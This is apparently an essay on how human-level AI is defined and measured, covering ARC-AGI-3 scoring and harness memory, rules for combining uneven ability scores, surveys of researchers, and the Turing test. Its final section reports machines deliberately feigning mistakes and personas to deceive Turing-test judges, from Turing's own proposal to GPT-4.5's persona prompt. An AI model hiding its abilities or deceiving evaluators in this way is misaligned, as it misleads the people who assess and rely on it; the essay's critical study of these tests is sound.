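To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet gives high value to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. He also wants tests to assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. He doesn't claim that this is the one true definition of intelligence, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by the word comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. His definition is a good account of the learning half of human-level AI. But an experienced nurse who has become slow to learn new things would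 score low on his formula, even though she would still be very useful in a hospital.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of tests based on these ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The test of the same name consists of small video games with no instructions.

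The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

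The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also had programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, counts 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for competitions.

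The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and later levels count for more. The penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many loses three-quarters of the credit for that level. No amount of reasoning between moves lowers the score.

To get the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each level's baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

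The foundation's finding that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, and half of those who finished needed at least as many actions as the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a lower human score, but the scoring rule makes a figure well below 100% quite plausible.

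Systems' scores rose from almost nothing to near the top of the scale within six months. The harness in the table is the software that shows the game to a model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

| System | Games | Standard harness | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, March 2026 | official test | below 1% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | semi-private | 0.18% | not reported |
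| GPT-5.5 | semi-private | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with its provider's memory features and the most reasoning allowed. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It found instead that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

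Astra's best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted. The score doesn't account for this difference, though it would matter to an employer.

### Which system did the learning?

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

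OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

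Memory made more difference to Astra's score than extended reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no extended reasoning, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with the maximum amount.

Training fixes a language model's internal settings, and they don't change while it plays a game, so whatever it finds out about the game has to be in the material that the harness gives back to it. If "the system" learned a game, then, the system must include the harness. We don't have to make this distinction for people because nobody can remove a person's memory and test the rest.

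The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and someone who forgot everything except a few notes would probably do much worse. OpenAI also uses these memory features in its ordinary products, so they aren't a special aid for puzzle games. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But Astra's lower score with the standard harness is only weak evidence that it can't learn.

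People shouldn't compare scores from the adapter with scores from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the improvement. TNW had also published this comparison.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built game-specific tools such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together. We could give people the same tools and compare again.

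ARC Prize says Astra has surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most take a person only a few minutes. Learning a job can take months, and much of the difficulty is in retaining what one learns over that time. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5, an earlier model, a score of zero for this ability.

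### The objection that humans are specialised

Some critics think people are the wrong model for general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because programs can estimate someone's age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and Yampolskiy thinks no unaided person could learn to do either.

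He also quotes an example from Yann LeCun, who later co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. LeCun is sure that if a surgeon rerouted them through a device that scrambled them in a fixed random pattern, even in infancy, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain would receive the same information, but it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

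Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points but bad at finding the longest one. They do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* answers that people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

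The critics are right that human abilities are specialised, but this, like the similar objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, counts mainly against the word "general". LeCun himself has said that there may be such a thing as human-level AI. Yampolskiy's definition is so demanding that his conclusion follows almost immediately. He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. This is true if AGI must be able to learn everything learnable, but hardly anyone who uses Nilsson's test means that.

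Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent combining all the programs of 2020 might already beat any individual person on Legg and Hutter's measure. This is much less certain than he makes it sound, because the measure gives most weight to simple, unfamiliar environments, where a collection of translation and game-playing programs might do no better than Deep Blue.

Chollet accepts that humans are specialised but draws the opposite conclusion to LeCun's. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but even the fittest athlete would die on Venus. We can still measure fitness, as long as we choose activities that matter to us. Chollet thinks we can measure intelligence in the same way, using tasks that matter to humans, because they are the only range we can sensibly assess at present.

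LeCun and his co-authors would rather not benchmark AI against human performance, since doing so directs attention away from valuable things that people can't do. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They also expect specialized systems to do better than general ones in practice, so they think different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry.

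That may be good advice for engineers, but their definition still begins with the tasks humans can do. Beyond those, it depends on which tasks have "utility", which they don't define. We can at least observe the human range, which includes thousands of jobs that people demonstrably learn. A machine that could learn them too would matter a great deal, even if it never made sense of scrambled nerve fibres.

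### Does it matter how much data the machine needs?

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If one became able to do most office jobs, Nilsson's employment test would count all of those jobs in its favor, whereas Chollet's formula would greatly lower its score, because the formula divides skill by everything the system needed to acquire that skill.

An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't establish how efficiently a system learns. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as equivalent to efficiency in learning, but the score counts only actions inside the game. A system that had already practised on a million similar games would look like a very fast learner. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to prevent this by making each game unlike the others and keeping most of them private.

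The foundation has reason to worry about models being trained on its puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Gemini 3 was tested on the older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers, it used the correct colour for each number although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. By September 2026, 25 of the new games had been public for months, so developers could have generated plenty of practice material for those too. We can't tell from Astra's low action counts whether any of them did.

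Defenders of systems that need a lot of data can point out that people don't start from nothing either. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps we should compare a model's training with that instead of with a childhood. Chollet answers that evolution can encode only a limited amount in the genes, mostly stable facts about objects, space, number and other agents, which we largely share with other primates. People have to learn skills such as accountancy during their lifetimes.

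I think this answers only part of the defence. Chollet doesn't count inborn ways of learning as prior knowledge, because he regards them as part of intelligence itself. If training on huge amounts of text teaches a model how to learn as well as what the answers are, some of that training should count in its favour. It is hard to say how much, since the same text may teach both.

The amount of data a system needs matters most when a task is new. In 2019, Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive from labelled examples alone. A developer with enough money can collect more driving data, but a small firm with an unusual way of handling complaints may have only a few hundred past cases and can't buy a million more. A new employee could learn the procedure from a few dozen cases. A system that couldn't would fall short at the job itself,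 whatever we thought about how it learned. A machine could still be human-level if it needed an enormous amount of training before starting work, but not if it needed that much again for every new task.

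## Adding up unequal abilities

Even a machine that learns new tasks quickly will be much better at some than at others, so whoever judges it needs a rule for combining the results. Athletics has official tables that convert a long jump and a shot put into points on one scale. There are no agreed tables for mental abilities, and the verdict on a machine can depend on which sensible-looking rule the judge chooses.

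### One system under several rules

Suppose we test a system on four tasks and set the human baseline at 100 on each. The system scores 1,000 in arithmetic, 120 in reading, 90 in planning and 60 in learning a new game.

| Combination rule | How it works | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | take the weakest score | 60 | no |
| Plain average | add the scores and divide by four | 317.5 | yes |
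| Geometric mean | multiply the scores and take the fourth root | about 160 | yes |
| Capped average | count every score above 100 as 100, then average | 87.5 | no |
| Share of tasks at parity | count the tasks with a score of at least 100 | 2 of 4 | only if half is enough |

The system easily passes on a plain average, but 1,000 of its 1,270 points come from arithmetic. A pocket calculator with the same arithmetic score and zero on everything else would average 250 and also pass. This is a good reason to reject the plain average when scores have no upper limit.

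The geometric mean is harder to inflate with one very high score. A zero on any task makes it zero, so the calculator scores zero. But the system's arithmetic score still makes up for its weaknesses on the other three tasks, where its geometric mean is only about 87.

The choice of units also affects the result. If the arithmetic test counts correct sums per minute, a machine can score 1,000 or a billion. If it measures the share of correct answers, and people get 95% right, the highest possible score is about 105. Replacing 1,000 with 105 lowers the plain average to about 94 and the geometric mean to about 91, so the system now fails under both rules although its abilities haven't changed. The minimum, the capped average and the share of tasks at parity stay the same because they ignore how far the arithmetic score is above 100.

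### What the published definitions imply

Definitions of human-level AI and AGI seldom include a rule for combining abilities, but their wording usually implies one. The expert surveys' "every task" and the ARC Prize Foundation's "any skill a human can" both work like the minimum. The four-task system fails these definitions because it falls short on planning and the new game, and either shortfall alone would be enough.

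Müller and Bostrom, AISafety.info and Google DeepMind all use some version of "most", which refers to a share of tasks. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is similar but presumably gives more weight to work that earns more. Two tasks out of four isn't most, so the system fails here as well, but it would pass if its planning score rose from 90 to 100. How badly a system fails a task doesn't affect the result, so three scores of 100 and a zero would pass, even if the zero were for learning anything new.

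Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both use weighted averages or totals. Legg and Hutter limit the reward in each environment, so an agent can't make up for failing everywhere else by getting a very large reward in one. But that limit is the same for all agents and isn't based on human performance.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, likewise start from an average, defining a model's generality as its expected score, between 0 and 1, on tasks drawn from the full mix it might face. But they point out that two systems with the same average may behave very differently, because one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. A call centre could use the first system by passing difficult calls to its staff, but it would have to supervise the second on easy calls, where nobody expects mistakes.

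Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to plot success against difficulty. They prefer systems that succeed on easier tasks and whose success rate then falls cleanly as tasks get harder. Their measure of generality rises as a system's successes cluster more tightly at the easy end. By this measure alone, a system that can do only the very easiest tasks would count as extremely general, because its successes cluster most tightly. Evaluators would also have to report how difficult the tasks were.

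### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

The best-known capped average comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They base it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy of human abilities, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

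The framework gives ten broad abilities 10 percentage points each and divides the points among narrower skills. A system gets full marks for doing what a well-educated adult can do, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
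| Mathematics | solve a geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4% | 4% |
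| Visual processing | spot what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Tests of long-term memory storage check whether a system retains information from past interactions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the novel draft they showed it yesterday, or for a balance sheet in the format they discussed with it earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on these tests.

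GPT-5's mathematics can't make up for this, because it already has all ten points. A later model that regularly proved new theorems would get the same ten. Without the cap, a model could reach 100% with no long-term memory storage. GPT-5 has 47 points from its other abilities, so it would need 53 points in mathematics, a little over five times the human standard.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They say a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store long-term memories has a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because the total could mislead people.

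Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model may reread all of a company's software at the start of every conversation instead of remembering it. They object that this is expensive and breaks down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. This is an empirical claim about the workaround. If a system with good notes could do a month's work as reliably as an employee, the missing memory would matter much less to an employer, although the system would still score zero for memory.

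The framework is stricter than it looks. No score can exceed its cap, so a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks on everything. With 100% as the pass mark, the capped average is as strict as the minimum and differs only in giving partial credit below that mark. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which goes well beyond having a college degree. Since so few people reach even the median on ten abilities at once, most graduates would probably score below 100%. It would help to know what a group of real graduates scores, because 57% falls much further below an average of 95% than one of 75%.

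The totals are also rough. The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed test, so people grade systems by hand and may disagree. Its examples assume English. As of August 2026, the official site for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, from which we can infer little about newer models.

### How much should one weak ability cost?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that even a capped average is too forgiving and wants a score that rewards balance. With a capped average, a system can appear more than halfway to human level while completely lacking an ability that many others depend on. People reason with what they hold in working memory, for example, and learning something is of little use if they forget it overnight.

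He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. As *p* goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

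| Exponent | Rule | Four-task system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain average | 317.5 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | between plain and geometric | about 224 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | geometric mean | about 160 | 0% | 16% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | about 108 | 0% | 0% |

Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the framework's current figure. Rather than choose one exponent, he averaged the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gave 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

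GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for long-term memory storage is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing that zero with one millionth of the human standard. He calls this floor a minimal detectable competence, but nobody measured it. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%, and with one trillionth, about 4%. The result therefore depends more on the choice of floor than on GPT-5's test performance. The 24% figure also depends partly on this choice.

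Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% of the human standard while leaving its other scores unchanged. The plain average rose by only three points, as it would with a 30-point improvement in vision, but the geometric mean rose from 16% to about 55%. The choice of rule therefore affects which improvements seem worth making.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% on his measure is closer to those scores than its plain average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason for it to equal a percentage of human ability. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the plain average.

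The stricter rules also become implausible when we apply them to narrower skills, because almost everyone is very bad at something if the list of skills is long enough. Fourati recalculated the scores for some of the ten abilities from their components. GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60% of the human standard to almost nothing because it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. By the same rule, a person with face blindness could get almost nothing for vision, and a tone-deaf interpreter almost nothing for hearing.

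Whether to multiply a system's scores on different abilities or average them depends on whether one failure ruins the rest of the work. If a job has four steps that all have to go right, and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job only about 66% of the time. Multiplying suits this kind of work. But if a clinic uses the system for four separate jobs, such as writing letters and checking invoices, failing at one doesn't ruin the others, and an average describes the system's usefulness better. Memory is probably closer to the first case, since most jobs need it, while musical judgement is closer to the second.

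If scores are capped at 100, all these rules give 100 to a system that scores 100 on every ability and less to any other system, whatever the exponent. Fourati disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how to describe a system that still falls short on some abilities.

### Is every weighting arbitrary?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no formula of this sort can be the right one. They ask us to imagine carefully dividing thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56. But another formula, about as plausible as ours, would give a very different number, and we would have no way to know which one to believe.

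GPT-5's results show how easily this can happen, even with weights that someone could defend. Its total rises from 57% to about 66% if we double the weight of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but falls to 50% if we double the weight of the three memory abilities instead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that there is a single thing for such a formula to measure. Recognising objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take intelligence, but it isn't clear that they belong in one measure. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thinking, but any weight we gave it would be our own invention. Other animals make the choice of tasks look even more arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, just as humans have it even though they can't detect electrical fields in water.

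Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unexpected patterns. Strangeness can also appear within a single ability. Software that correctly labels a huge variety of photographs may mislabel one after a change that no human can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such mistakes don't prove the software understands nothing, as critics often claim, because people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. A single bizarre failure or an excellent IQ score is therefore poor evidence about a system's overall ability. They would drop the sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

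They are right about the precise numbers, but a vague scale can still settle clear cases, just as McCarthy could say who climbed Mount Everest despite its vague edges. For example, GPT-5 matched GPT-4 on three of the ten abilities and beat it on the other seven, so it comes out ahead under any weighting that gives those seven any weight. Some comparisons with people are just as clear. Every average lies between a system's lowest and highest scores, so a system that beats the human baseline on every task passes under all the rules, and one that falls below it on every task fails under all of them.

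Few machines are worse than people at everything, since even a calculator is good at arithmetic. But we can still rule out formulas that give absurd results, such as the plain average by which the calculator passed, and we can make some comparisons without choosing the correct metric. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Similarly, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the best AI was far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability".

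This reply doesn't help with the four-task system, which passes under the geometric mean and fails under the capped average. Reasonable people could prefer either rule. Whether the system is human-level has no definite answer until someone chooses one, and its four scores are more informative than either verdict. Machines will probably produce many more of these borderline cases than people do, because their abilities are much more uneven.

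### Do AI models' scores rise and fall together?

Weights matter less when abilities are correlated. If models ranked in the same order on every test, any weighting would keep that order. Human test scores correlate well enough for the g factor to summarise much of the variation in them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor among AI models.

He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five tests in his main set, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

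Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of five tests that captures the most variation among models. It accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for human mental tests. The five tests had almost equal weights, so a model's position on this general factor is practically the plain average of its scores once they are on a common scale.

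Part of the 90% arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Any two things that grow over the same years will correlate, as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies do. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variance, so models that are unusually good at one test for their release date tend to be unusually good at the others too. He also cites Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in a much larger sample of 591 models. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than "intelligence".

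Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as developers began to specialise. It captured 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven models from the following six months. The samples are tiny, and he calls the statistical conclusions provisional. Another possible explanation is that models were approaching full marks on some tests, where scores hardly differ and small random differences weaken the correlations.

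Krakauer also thinks that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively once he removes the general factor, with an average correlation of −0.24. But the method nearly guarantees this. If we subtract each model's overall level from its five scores, what remains has to cancel out, because a model can't be above its own average on everything. With *n* tests that have equal weights and vary equally, the average correlation among the remainders is −1/(n − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, almost the same as his result, and it would hold even if no model had gained one ability at the expense of another. The pairs that still correlate positively are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate science, and school arithmetic correlates with programming.

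Models can show a strong general factor and still have profiles unlike a human's, because the analysis detects only differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model did, this ability couldn't correlate with anything, and a generation of models could show a perfect general factor despite having no lasting memory.

The factor gives some support to ranking models by a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such number, which was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The number is useful for comparing the two models, but to say whether either is human-level, we would also need to know how people score and how much a serious weakness should count.

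### "Every task" and "any occupation" in expert surveys

Small differences in wording can change forecasts of human-level AI by decades. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks some participants when machines will meet its "every task" standard. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

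The newest edition appeared in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. For all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2098, 56 years later.

This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Deciding what to do next, as when a nurse chooses which patient to see, is also a task, so the first question already covers it. Taken literally, both questions apply the minimum rule to roughly the same work.

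Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, although the different definitions and ways of asking may explain part of it. People may interpret "every task" too loosely. They may think of typical tasks, such as translating a page, while "any occupation" makes them look for a job that would be especially hard for machines. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

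The gap also appeared in the previous edition, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 participants. The two median dates were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review confuses one rule with another, however, by describing the "every task" question in the words of Müller and Bostrom's older survey, which asked only about most professions.

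The wording of the question has changed researchers' forecasts more than eight years of progress in AI. The median date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest edition. That 19-year shift is about a third of the 56-year gap between the newest edition's median dates for the two questions, 2042 and 2098. A writer can therefore make human-level AI sound close or distant by choosing which of the two dates to quote.

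Neither date is very firm. Only about 10% of the researchers responded, leaving 1,580 usable sets of answers. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal AI Impacts used to choose whom to invite. The answers also predate GPT-5.

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Twenty-three of the 103 said such a system already exists. The poll was small and surveyed different people almost two years later, so the wording can't explain all of the difference.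 Still, a researcher could say without contradiction that AGI exists in this sense and that machines won't be able to take over every occupation until the 2090s.

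## Why reproducing human weaknesses is not the goal

Under every rule used to combine the four-task system's scores, lowering one score can never turn a fail into a pass. In the Turing test, by contrast, a machine can improve its chances by seeming slow, ignorant or bad at arithmetic.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy on arithmetic problems. He answered that the machine "would not attempt to give the right answers", but would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial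 Stupidity*).

Imitating human arithmetic mistakes takes some skill. Suppose the interrogator asks for 48 + 67, which is 115. Someone who forgets to carry the one will say 105, so 105 is a believable mistake, while 9 or 70,000 would look odd. The machine also has to judge which sums people find hard and how long they take over them. So it needs a model of human error as well as the ability to add, and that model doesn't enable it to do any sums it couldn't do before.

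Trazzi and Yampolskiy make this point more formally. A complete account of human limits would specify which questions a person could answer in a given time and which answers the person would probably give. Anyone who had such an account could use it to pass the Turing test, so producing it must be at least roughly as hard as passing the test. This applies only to a complete account, and a machine can much more easily just claim to be bad at arithmetic.

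### Artificial stupidity in contests

The Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, rewarded simple tricks of this kind. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford describe a winning program that was programmed to mistype a word sometimes, then backspace and correct it at the speed of a human typist. Another, A.L.I.C.E., won three times between 2000 and 2004 by choosing from a very long list of canned answers. In a similar contest, the program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. Its persona was a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges forgave its bad English and ignorance.

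People call such deliberate limits *artificial stupidity*. In Turing's example, the machine hides an ability it has. Goostman's mistakes instead gave the judges an innocent explanation for what the program couldn't do. The same trick can therefore make a very strong machine or a very weak one seem human.

Hayes and Ford argue that a machine built to pass the Turing test would be an "artificial con artist". It would have to think constantly about the impression it was making and make its human rival look mechanical. They add that people can fail the test too. Some Loebner Prize judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised and informative paragraphs.

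They also object to the test as an experiment, because it is designed to find no difference. If the judge can't tell the two players apart, the machine may be intelligent, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions.

### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

Language models have since done much better than the Loebner programs. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), describes the full design and adds a longer test.

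Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of only eight messages each.

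Some models received little more than background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a *persona prompt*, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Persona prompt? | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
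| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model or its knowledge. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. ELIZA can't write a program or explain a tax rule, so the test is a poor guide to how much a system can do.

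Interrogators mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and explained their verdicts by style and conversational flow much more often than by knowledge. Some of their most accurate verdicts were about witnesses who didn't know something that "any AI should know". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

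The persona prompt also changed the models' tone and vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the mistakes contributed. It does suggest that imitating people takes separate knowledge, which the researchers had to supply. They chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. Bergen thinks the models could appear human but were less good at working out what that would take.

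Jones and Bergen partly answered the objection that the test looks for no difference. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine, and they tested whether any model won *more* than half of its games. GPT-4.5 did in both groups. An exact replica of the human witnesses would win about half the time, so GPT-4.5 was not a replica even in a five-minute chat; it matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did.

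Extending the conversation to 15 minutes made less difference than one might expect. This version had 205 new participants and used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17% (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested imitation beyond conversation by comparing 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, such as captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. This is closer to a test for a replica, since a system has to respond as people do on each task. A high score would still not show that the system is good at any of them.

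Erika Johnson of UC San Diego also mentions the GPT-4.5 result in an article about four scholars there who argue that current language models already amount to AGI.

### Aeroplanes and birds

In the 1990s, when no program could hold a convincing conversation, Hayes and Ford argued that passing the Turing test would be a bad goal even if someone could achieve it. They wrote that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless." They pointed out that there is no shortage of humans, and that computers are often valuable because they aren't like us.

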